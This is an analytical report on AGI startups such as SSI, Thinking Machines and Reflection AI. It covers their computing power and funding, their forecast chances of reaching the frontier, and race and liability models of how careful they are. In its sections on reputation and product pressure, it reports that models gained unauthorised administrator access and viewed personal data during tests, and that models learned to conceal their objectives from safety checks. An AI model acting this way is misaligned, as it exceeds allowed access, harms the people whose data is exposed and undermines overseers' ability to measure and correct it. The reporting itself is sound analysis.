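SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025. Nvidia followed with an investment in July 2026 but did not state the amount in its announcement (NVIDIA, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of "multiple billions", and FutureSearch counts it as $5 billion, for a total of about $8 billion.

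The deal also gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which the companies say will increase its computing power about tenfold. The resulting total is hard to estimate because SSI has not disclosed its chips, power use or data centre sites, so FutureSearch had to infer its capacity from its funding and partnerships. SSI had mostly used Google's chips before the deal, and moving its software to Nvidia's will take time.

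Thinking Machines has the largest plans. Nvidia has agreed to provide at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, and FutureSearch estimates that a separate deal with Google Cloud covers roughly 0.05 to 0.2 gigawatts. But the Nvidia systems could cost about $50 billion to use, and Thinking Machines has raised little more than $2 billion. Most of that came from a seed round that Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) calls a record. The company has been trying to raise about $5 billion more. In late November, FutureSearch lowered its median forecast for the company's computing power at the end of 2028 from 0.9 to 0.7 gigawatts, mainly because of doubts about financing.

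Reflection AI rents most of its computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month. At about $3,800 per chip per month, the rate FutureSearch gives for Anthropic, that would rent roughly 39,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip draws about 3.1 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the total is about 0.12 gigawatts. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so Reflection AI could lose most of its computing power in the middle of a training run.

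Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, which closed in December 2026, after FutureSearch had made its forecasts. Discovery Loop has not published how much computing power it has, but Dean says its experiments are already comparable in scale to those of much larger organisations.

The incumbents have far more computing power and money. OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic probably had more than a million. OpenAI is building towards ten gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly ten times FutureSearch's median forecast for Thinking Machines in 2028. The $12.5 billion that SSI might raise by 2028 is about a tenth of OpenAI's latest funding round.

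These comparisons somewhat overstate the gap in computing power for research, because incumbents use many of their chips to serve customers, while SSI can use all of its chips for experiments and training. The company with the most chips also doesn't always have the best model. Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and FutureSearch's forecaster still calls it the top lab of 2026. But Anthropic still had a large number of chips, so its example is little evidence of whether a company could lead with a few tens of thousands.

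Computing power may also be getting cheaper. Chip rental prices were falling by December 2026, according to a report from The Information listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. The head of Luma AI, a startup that trains its own models, called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs. Lower prices help the incumbents too, so they will narrow the gap only if the startups are held back by money rather than by the supply of chips.

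The companies' staff numbers vary more than one would expect from their funding. Reflection AI grew from about 60 people to 230 in roughly a year. SSI has stayed at around 50, and FutureSearch could identify only two of them as former senior staff of the big three labs. A company that depends on a few well-known researchers can quickly lose much of its advantage if they leave. Thinking Machines has lost four of its six original co-founders, and three returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

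### The first models

Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026 and made its weights public. The model has 975 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. It scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch. Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale, including a large revision on 27 October, so scores are only comparable within one version.

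| Model | Company | Score in October 2026, before the revision | Score in November 2026, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 25 | – |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | 26 | – |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | 30 | 18 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | – | 31 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, a Chinese challenger | – | 46 to 47 |
| Best model from Meta | Meta | – | 50 |
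| Needed to rank highly | | 54 for fifth place | 51 to 55 for tenth place |

Inkling uses about 41 billion parameters at a time and Inkling-Small uses 12 billion, but Inkling scored slightly lower. That is a bad sign for a company whose plan depends on a huge increase in computing power, because it had not yet made a larger model perform better than a smaller one. Inkling 2 Small, the company's best model by November, was still more than 20 points short of the top ten.

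Thinking Machines Lab says it did not design Inkling to be the strongest model. Fortune (2026) reports that the company is also not trying to make money from Inkling, and that its revenue comes from Tinker, a service that lets customers such as the hedge fund Bridgewater adapt models to their own work. Inkling's scores may therefore understate what the company's researchers could do if they put everything into one large model. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation* gives the company a 14% chance of reaching the top ten before 2028, while another FutureSearch forecast gives 5%.

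Reflection AI released Beam 1.0, a 501-billion-parameter model with public weights, on 16 October. The company wants to build the best open-weight model in the world, but Beam was 16 points behind the leading one at launch and is now almost 30 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the revised scale. FutureSearch gives Reflection AI a 5% chance of leading the open-weight ranking at any time before 2028. Reflection AI is already training a larger model, which will be a better test because the company's main computing cluster only became available in June.

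As of 26 November, FutureSearch had found no model, paper, product or public demonstration from SSI. In August the investor Gavin Baker, whose fund has a stake in the company, said that its first model would come out within days. Globes reported that other investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress, and that a researcher at the University of Toronto had described using an impressive model from an unnamed secretive company. Experts cited by Globes said SSI had found a way for a model to update its weights while it reads, so that it keeps learning after training. No model appeared in August, and rumours of a launch in October also proved wrong.

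FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* gives a 3% chance that SSI will release or announce anything before the end of 2026, down from 38% in August, and a 40% chance that it will still have released nothing by the end of 2028. The most likely releases by then are a research paper or demonstration (30%) and a model that developers can use over the internet (24%). Sutskever has said that even his straight-shot plan would probably involve a gradual release, so SSI is less likely to release nothing until it has built superintelligence than its slogan implies.

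### Is investing in these companies a bet against self-improving AI?

FutureSearch's forecaster argues that people who invest in neolabs are "betting against superintelligence". OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to automate their research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. If they succeed, the argument goes, the companies with the best models and the most chips will improve fastest, and the startups will fall further behind. FutureSearch expects superhuman AI around 2031, when even SSI would have only about a 50% chance of having reached the frontier. On this view, investing in a startup makes sense only if progress slows for a decade, probably because language models stop improving.

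Some evidence suggests the leaders are speeding up. FutureSearch says progress inside Anthropic is about twice its historical rate. Anthropic has also introduced defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. These defences remove a shortcut that smaller companies could have used to keep up.

The claim about what investors believe is weaker, since some of them are openly betting on self-improvement. GV, Alphabet's venture capital firm, co-led a $650 million investment in the startup Recursive Superintelligence, and GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* explains the idea as "AI is code, and now AI can code". Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop* says the company will begin by automating machine-learning research and will be its own first customer. Dean says that by various metrics his staff are at least ten times as productive per person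 as teams he has seen elsewhere, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). He doesn't specify the metrics, so the figure is better evidence of what the company is trying to do than of what it has achieved.

Some companies that sell "self-improving AI" are not in this race. Noeri, which two Stanford professors founded in 2026, raised $110 million in November. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) explains that the company's system adjusts a customer's instructions, tools and models, and that a person approves each change. Noeri could do well without building a frontier model or starting the kind of runaway improvement that FutureSearch has in mind.

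Investors can also make money from a company that never reaches the frontier. Thinking Machines might build a profitable business around Tinker. A larger company might buy Reflection AI to get its staff. Globes suggests that Nvidia will probably recover its investment in SSI by selling chips to SSI. Many of these investments are therefore very weak evidence of when the investors expect superintelligence.

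It is also uncertain how much automated research would speed up AI progress. METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) how various developments would change the chance of AI progress tripling in speed. The experts thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some of the superforecasters were much more sceptical. FutureSearch itself warned in 2025, in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, that automated research would run into real-world constraints. An AI system can devise experiments quickly, but it still needs chips to run them. This need for chips favours the incumbents, though it would also slow the runaway lead that the argument requires.

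A new method might let a startup reach the frontier without repeating all of the incumbents' work. If SSI has a model that keeps learning from what it reads, it might need much less training data and computing power than its rivals, but so far there are only rumours that it has one. Sutskever said of the Nvidia deal that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up", so he still wants a very large computer. An incumbent that learned of the method could also try it on more chips than SSI has. A breakthrough would therefore give SSI a lead only while it kept the details secret, which is one reason for a company like SSI to publish nothing.

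Fast followers are better evidence against FutureSearch's argument. Meta and xAI were only months behind the leaders in July 2026. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scored about the same in June 2026 as GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Yet none of the three had a model in the top ten in November, so they would all fail FutureSearch's test. A company can stay a few months behind the frontier for years.

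These followers also have years of experience that the new startups lack. An eight-month lag would matter more if the leaders sped up. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it amounts to about 9 points, and at twice that speed it would be about 19.

FutureSearch's forecaster predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the startups has "anything serious". That may well be right, but the forecasts support less confidence. They give SSI a 10% chance of having a frontier model by November 2027, more than three years before FutureSearch's date for superhuman AI.

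### Watching a company that publishes nothing

Any particular startup is unlikely to reach the frontier soon, but there are several of them. FutureSearch gives Reflection AI a 25% chance of reaching it by September 2029, and gives SSI, Thinking Machines, Ineffable and Discovery Loop at least 10% each. If these outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be at least 1 − 0.75 × 0.9⁴, or about 51%. They are not fully independent, because faster progress at the incumbents would hurt all five. But however correlated they are, the chance is at least 25%, since Reflection AI alone has that chance. A safety analyst can reasonably ignore most of these companies today but shouldn't plan on ignoring all of them until 2030.

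Reflection AI and Thinking Machines will be fairly easy to follow if they keep releasing weights. SSI and Ineffable are more likely to surprise people, and computing power is probably the most useful early sign of their progress. FutureSearch notes that a new generation of frontier models currently takes training runs that cost billions of dollars and use hundreds of megawatts. Clusters of that size are hard to hide completely because they need sites, grid connections and suppliers. SSI will deserve a closer look when its Vera Rubin systems start running. Computing power would stop being a useful sign if SSI found a method that needed far fewer chips, though that breakthrough would also make the company most worth watching.

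Leaks are less reliable. The August rumours about SSI had an investor's name and an apparent witness behind them, but no launch followed. Analysts who react to each story will waste effort and may pay less attention when one is true.

Some outsiders do know more. Nvidia says it got "rare access" to SSI's research before it invested. Nvidia's enthusiasm is weak evidence because it now owns part of SSI and supplies its chips, but the arrangement shows that SSI will show an outsider its work when it has a reason to. An independent evaluator could have similar access and report only whether a model had passed an agreed level of ability in an area such as hacking or biology. SSI could keep its method secret, and everyone else would learn about a dangerous model before SSI released its first product.

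## Do AGI startups have weaker reasons to be careful?

A small company has less to lose from a disaster than a large one, which is the best reason to expect AGI startups to take less care than incumbents. This applies most clearly to accidents that would bankrupt a startup but not an incumbent. Size matters much less for the worst disasters, which no AI company could pay for. Some other incentives make startups more careful, and some make them less careful. For example, a startup with no customers has no launch dates to meet, but it also can't lose customers if something goes wrong.

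### Liability

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed how this reason weakens when the company can't afford to pay. He calls people and companies "judgment proof" if a court could order them to pay more than they have. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid an accident that would cost $100,000 as one that would cost $30,000, because either would take all of it.

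Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is cost-justified, which Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, defines as costing less than the expected harm it prevents. But a company that considers only its own money counts the damage only up to the value of its assets. A company with $500 billion in assets would save 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion, in expected losses, so it would pay for the precaution. A company with $1 billion would save only 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million, so it would not. A company with $5 billion would break even.

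The table applies this calculation to four real companies. The startups' figures are the amounts they have raised, including money they have already spent. Anthropic's figure, from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), is the cash it had in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public.

| Company | Money | Value of the precaution if the accident would cost $100 billion | Value if it would cost $10 trillion |
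|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | $12 million | $12 million |
| Thinking Machines | About $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | $80 million | $80 million |
| Anthropic | $131 billion | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Everyone affected | – | $1 billion | $100 billion |

In the $100 billion case, Discovery Loop and Thinking Machines would skip the precaution, while SSI and Anthropic would pay for it. The amount of money a company has therefore matters more than whether analysts call it a startup. In the $10 trillion case, even Anthropic would count only about 1% of the benefit. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem in its share-sale prospectus, warning that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

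A company's assets also affect which precautions it takes. A safeguard that halved the damage from the $100 billion accident without preventing it would save Anthropic $50 billion if the accident happened. Discovery Loop would go bankrupt either way, so the safeguard would be worth nothing to it. A startup that cared only about liability would therefore have especially little reason to work on containing accidents, for instance by preparing a fast way to shut down a model that had copied itself onto other computers.

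Companies that can't cover their damages sometimes take too much care, though *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* finds that this never happens with safeguards that only reduce the size of the harm. It can happen with others because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost its safety budget anyway, which makes safety spending slightly cheaper. The discount is only as large as the chance of bankruptcy, so if that chance is 1%, a $50 million precaution effectively costs $49.5 million. That would not change Discovery Loop's decision.

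The legal rule makes more difference. The calculation above assumes strict liability, where a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and courts regard it as part of proper care. A company that takes it then escapes the whole 2% risk of having to pay, so it will take the precaution once it has $2.5 billion, instead of the $5 billion needed under strict liability. This works only if courts can tell what proper care is, which may be hard when a startup is using a training method nobody else has tried.

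Liability can also fail to discourage projects that are too dangerous to start. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because the company can't lose more than it has. If an AI project had a 1% chance of causing the $100 billion accident, the expected harm would be $1 billion, but Discovery Loop would expect to lose only $12 million.

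Insurance would make a company take more of the harm into account, but a poor company has little reason to buy it. If a company with $1 billion insured itself against a $100 billion accident, 99% of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. Governments could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell finds that this improves care only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. Insurers can easily check that a power company has installed a safety device, but it is harder to tell how well the company trains its operators. Much of AI safety is closer to training operators, which makes it harder to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity.

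Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to richer parties that can influence the company. If courts could collect damages from Nvidia for an accident at SSI, Nvidia would have a strong reason to ask about safety when it inspected SSI's research. It would also have a reason not to invest in companies like SSI.

These figures count only cash. Owners also lose the value of their shares when a company fails, and investors valued SSI at $32 billion. If its owners count all of that as something to lose, the precaution is worth $320 million to them. But much of a young lab's value lies in a few researchers who could start again elsewhere. Large companies can also limit their losses by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. Startups do have weaker reasons to be careful than incumbents, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks from their cash alone.

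### Existing profits

Incumbents also have profits from their current products to protect, and economists disagree about whether this makes them slower or faster. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces the monopolist's own sales. An incumbent in that position loses less by spending longer on testing. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist that waits may lose its monopoly, so it will move early to keep rivals out.

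Both arguments use the same invented figures. Suppose that one incumbent dominates the market and that either it or a startup could build a better AI system.

| Who builds the new system | Incumbent's annual profit | Startup's annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10 billion | None |
| The incumbent | $15 billion | None |
| The startup | $4 billion | $8 billion |

If the incumbent isn't worried about the startup, it gains $5 billion a year by building the system. The startup would gain $8 billion, so it is in more of a hurry, as Arrow argued. But if the startup will build the system unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent will earn $15 billion a year if it builds the system first and $4 billion if it doesn't. It then has $11 billion a year at stake and will hurry more than the startup. This is Gilbert and Newbery's result, and it depends on competition reducing total profits,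 which in this example fall from $15 billion to $12 billion.

Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that Arrow's result can hold again under uncertainty. A monopolist will invest less than a newcomer in a breakthrough if nobody knows when it will come and it would make the old products worthless. AGI seems to fit, since its date is very uncertain and it could make today's chatbots obsolete.

However, no AI lab has a monopoly. Anthropic has to worry about OpenAI and Google even if it thinks every startup will fail. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this can't count on its current profits lasting. Arrow's argument is therefore a weak reason to expect incumbents to be patient in 2026, though it would be stronger if one of them pulled far ahead.

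### Reputation

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI, then a small startup, launched ChatGPT, Google employees asked why their company had no rival product. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research and now a founder of Discovery Loop, said Google had to be more cautious than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose if a chatbot gave wrong answers. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than two months later. Concern for its reputation did not hold Google back for long once a rival had a popular product.

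Today's incumbents have even more to lose. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Even if nobody won a lawsuit, a scandal that cut the share price by 5% at that value would cost shareholders $100 billion, as much as the accident in the liability example.

Investors have shown little sign of punishing safety problems so far. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator and looked at someone's personal information. Less than four weeks later, investors bought a record $81.3 billion of shares (CBS News, *Anthropic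 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They may have already factored the problem into the price they paid, and they might react very differently to an incident that hurt customers.

Shareholders also have little reason to care about harm that doesn't affect the company's finances. Anthropic's prospectus covers risks to investors at length, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little about the risks to everyone else. That is expected of a document meant to inform investors, but it shows how little public shareholders would do to protect people who neither own shares nor buy the product.

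Customers can even punish a company for being careful. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War called the company a risk to its supply chain. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and drive customers away however the court case ended. A startup with no customers could have set the same limits without losing any sales.

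A startup depends on a much smaller audience of investors and potential employees. SSI has put safety in its name, and after a serious accident it would find it hard to recruit people who care about safety. This could be a powerful incentive for a company of about 50 people to be careful. But an accident only damages a company's reputation if people find out about it, and faults in SSI's systems would be easier to hide than faults in a model with millions of users.

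Investors in these companies also pay mainly for research talent. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes how Flapping Airplanes, a startup that wants to train models on less data, raised $1 billion without a product or revenue. Its valuation rose from $1.5 billion to $6 billion in nine months. A reputation for good ideas was enough to raise the money, and the company had no customers who might have asked about safety.

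### Product pressure and the straight shot

SSI's straight-shot plan is meant to shield its research from the pressure to sell products so that it can "scale in peace", as the company puts it. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) describes SSI as refusing to chase frequent updates or records on model rankings.

Ilya Sutskever explained the reasoning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them into difficult trade-offs. A lab that stays out can concentrate on research and "come out only when we are ready". It also doesn't need the engineers and salespeople that a product requires.

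SSI is avoiding financial commitments like Anthropic's. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the rate it earned in the third quarter of 2026. According to Mills, some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and missing a payment on one could put others into default. A company with those bills can't easily delay a model for six months over a strange test result. Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve faster than its safety measures.

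But staying out of the product market does not remove all time pressure. If SSI believes that a careless rival might build superintelligence first, it has a reason to hurry even without customers. It also needs expensive computing power and has no income, so it can ignore the market only as long as its investors allow. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself" once the research was done.

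Sutskever had also begun to doubt the plan. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe" and gave two reasons the company might change course. Superintelligence could take a long time, and he expected AI that can learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He also said that people benefit from having powerful AI in the world, partly because they can't understand it from essays. He said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance.

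He also described superintelligence in a way that makes the straight shot harder to defend. He imagined a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Releasing it would involve a period of trial and error. If so, SSI could not finish making its product safe before anyone used it, because the system would keep changing as it learned. Tests run before release might reveal little about how the system would behave after it had learned a profession.

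SSI was still calling itself a straight-shot lab in July 2026. A month later, Globes reported that investors were pressing it for a product. That is plausible after two years of near silence, but the newspaper gave no source. If the pressure was real, Sutskever may have resisted it, or he may not have had anything good enough to release.

Patel argued for gradual release because he couldn't think of another field in which engineers had made something safe mainly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes became safer because people flew them, investigated the crashes and fixed the causes. The Linux operating system became more reliable in much the same way. Gradual release would also give people time to adapt to AI and reveal uses its developers had not imagined. Sutskever largely agreed. Even his straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the remaining question was how powerful the first public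 version should be.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also called for AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal could still be right even though it suits OpenAI's business, which depends on regular releases.

The aeroplane comparison works best for faults that are visible and limited in scale. An airline can ground its fleet after one crash, but a model that helps someone start an epidemic may do most of its damage before anyone can respond. Some faults may also stay hidden after release. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Developers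 can also find faults without a public release, as Anthropic did when its models broke into other systems during testing.

Gradual release still seems better than a straight shot for finding most problems, because thousands of outsiders will try things that 50 employees won't. The straight shot has one advantage: SSI can stop and investigate a strange result without disappointing a customer. Giving an independent evaluator access would preserve that advantage and expose some faults, but it would not show how the public uses a model.

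### Investors and founders

Most startups receive their money in stages. Investors pay for a year or two of work, look at the results and decide whether to pay for more. This limits their losses by letting them stop funding a project that isn't working. In a 1995 study of 794 companies with venture capital, the economist Paul Gompers found that investors checked progress more often when a company spent heavily on research and had few physical assets to sell if it failed. AGI startups closely fit that description.

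Staged payments could make a startup more careful if its investors treated safety as one of the results they wanted. But if the next payment depends on an impressive demonstration, managers have a reason to move people from safety testing to the demonstration. Before investing in SSI, Nvidia had a chance to ask how the startup tests its models. But in Nvidia's announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, looked forward to "new breakthroughs" and did not mention safety.

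Staged financing also makes the liability problem worse towards the end of each stage. A startup that raised $2 billion might have $300 million left when it goes back to its investors. The precaution in the earlier example would then be worth $3 million to it, down from $20 million at the start. The startup would also have the most to gain from a risky training run at that point, because a success would bring in new money and a failure would lose it little that it wasn't about to lose anyway. Startups may therefore be most dangerous in the months before a funding round.

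Very large early funding rounds relieve some of this pressure. SSI had raised $3 billion before the Nvidia deal, enough to pay 50 people for decades if they didn't need so many chips. Thinking Machines is in a more difficult position. Rojas reports that its revenue has passed $100 million a year, but that would cover very little of its planned computing bill.

Founders with enough control can refuse their investors. Sutskever told Patel that he had refused Meta's offer to buy SSI, and a founder who can turn down a sale can probably also delay a launch. But the same control lets a founder ignore colleagues who think a model is unsafe, and a small private company may have nobody else who can stop the launch.

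Founders can control incumbents too. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' profits against its effect on other people and its stated mission. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. Anthropic's public shareholders therefore can't force the founders to release a model, though they can sell their shares. Founder control makes safety depend on the founders' judgement at both SSI and Anthropic, so it does little to distinguish startups from incumbents.

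### What evidence could decide

Liability, reputation and staged financing all suggest that the least careful companies will be those with little money left and no customers, and that a startup will become more careful as it grows richer and better known. If so, Thinking Machines should be more careful now that it has paying customers than it was in early 2025, and SSI should be more careful after Nvidia's investment than it was before.

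The straight-shot argument leads to the opposite prediction about customers. If products make companies careless, safety work should suffer when a startup begins to sell something. Researchers could test this by following a company through its first launch. They would need to know how many people worked on safety before and after, how long the company tested each model, and whether it ever delayed a release because of the results. This would be more informative than comparing SSI with Anthropic, because those two companies differ in many ways.

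Arrow's argument and Gilbert and Newbery's could be tested in a similar way. If a startup showed that it had a very strong model, incumbents that had felt secure would be expected to shorten their testing and release their own models sooner. If they kept to their schedules, either they were not worried about the startup or they were already moving as fast as they could. Release dates alone would not distinguish these two explanations, but internal records of testing time might.

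The type of safety work a company does could also help to identify why it is careful. A company that worries mainly about liability will neglect safeguards that reduce damage far greater than it could pay for. A company that worries mainly about its reputation will fix the faults that customers notice and focus less on harm to other people. If a company is careful about both kinds of harm and no law or contract requires it, its founders probably care about safety for its own sake.

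That last possibility makes SSI hard to interpret. Its founders were already worried about superintelligence, so if the company is careful, that will be weak evidence that startups in general have good incentives. If SSI became careless, that would be stronger evidence about startups' incentives, because its founders set out to avoid the pressures they blamed for carelessness elsewhere.

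## Does another entrant make the race more dangerous?

A new lab makes the AI race more dangerous if it gets close to the leader, or if the leader fears that it has. In the best-known model of the race, an entrant that everyone knows to be far behind has no effect. In later models, a losing lab can also cause a disaster, so there is more reason to worry.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

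A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader has 0.8 and the next team 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only with a safety level below s − 0.3. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − 0.3 to that team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). It will hold back as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − 0.3, which simplifies to s ≤ 0.3/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses exactly 0.3/e. The general rule is:

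leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

When enmity is 1, the leader in this example chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. When enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

The rule also implies that average safety falls as teams join. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, n teams split that range into n + 1 gaps with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The leader's advantage is one of those gaps, so at an enmity of 1, average safety is also 1/(n + 1), matching the paper's formula. The last column of the table shows the result when no team knows any capability, including its own.

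| Teams | Average safety if all capabilities are public | Safety if nobody knows any capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 17% | 20% |

More teams mean less safety on average, but the effect of any one entrant depends on its capability relative to the other teams. Suppose a third team joins the teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, again at an enmity of 1. If its capability is 0.1, the leader is still 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival, so its safety stays at 0.3. If the entrant's capability is 0.7, the leader's safety drops to 0.1. An entrant can also make the race safer by taking a bigger lead than the old leader had. If the existing teams had 0.6 and 0.5, a newcomer with 0.9 would raise the winner's safety from 0.1 to 0.3.

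When three teams are racing and a fourth draws its capability at random, the fourth has a 50% chance of ranking below the second team and having no effect. The AGI startups are in a weaker position than a random entrant, since FutureSearch expects even the fastest to need more than four years to reach the frontier. If the incumbents know this, then under the model they have no reason to be less careful because of SSI or AMI Labs.

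### When nobody can see the entrant

That reassuring result depends on everyone knowing that the entrant is weak. SSI has released nothing, so its rivals have to guess.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved a version in which each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 1, a team's safety is then its capability divided by the number of teams. A leader with a capability of 0.8 would choose a safety level of about 0.27 against two rivals and 0.2 against three. The leader becomes less careful even if the extra rival has no chance of winning, because it can't tell that the rival is weak. A weak startup can therefore make the race more dangerous by keeping its capability secret.

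Adding rivals can make the race safer when capability matters much more than corner-cutting. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, the paper's formula gives a 1.3% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

The paper is better known for finding that more information can raise the risk, because two teams that discover they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

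This finding relies on the best score always winning, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studied races in which a small lead improves a competitor's chances without guaranteeing victory. In these races, revealing capabilities may lead competitors to race harder if they are close together and to relax if they are far apart. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), found that public information becomes the safer option once luck plays a large enough part.

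AI development involves a good deal of luck, and most of the startups are far behind. Both are reasons for openness about how capable their systems are. The original warning applies better to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are nearly level.

### Losers can cause disasters too

In the original race model, only the winner's AI can do harm, but a startup in fourth place could also lose control of a dangerous system. Emery and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous as the losers' share of the risk grows, because losers tend to be the less capable teams, which cut more corners on safety, and because every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

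Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice. A game is weak evidence about how a company with lawyers and a board would behave, but the result suggests that a late entrant may be less careful than its founders expect.

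The leaders' precautions matter in this version as well. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of the same research, recommends that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to high-capability actors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. Its reasoning is that a leader has less incentive to spend on safety when much of the danger comes from other companies.

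*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a more detailed model in which every lab contributes to the danger. Labs decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Devoting more brings them to the goal sooner and improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab. Each lab considers only its own share of that risk.

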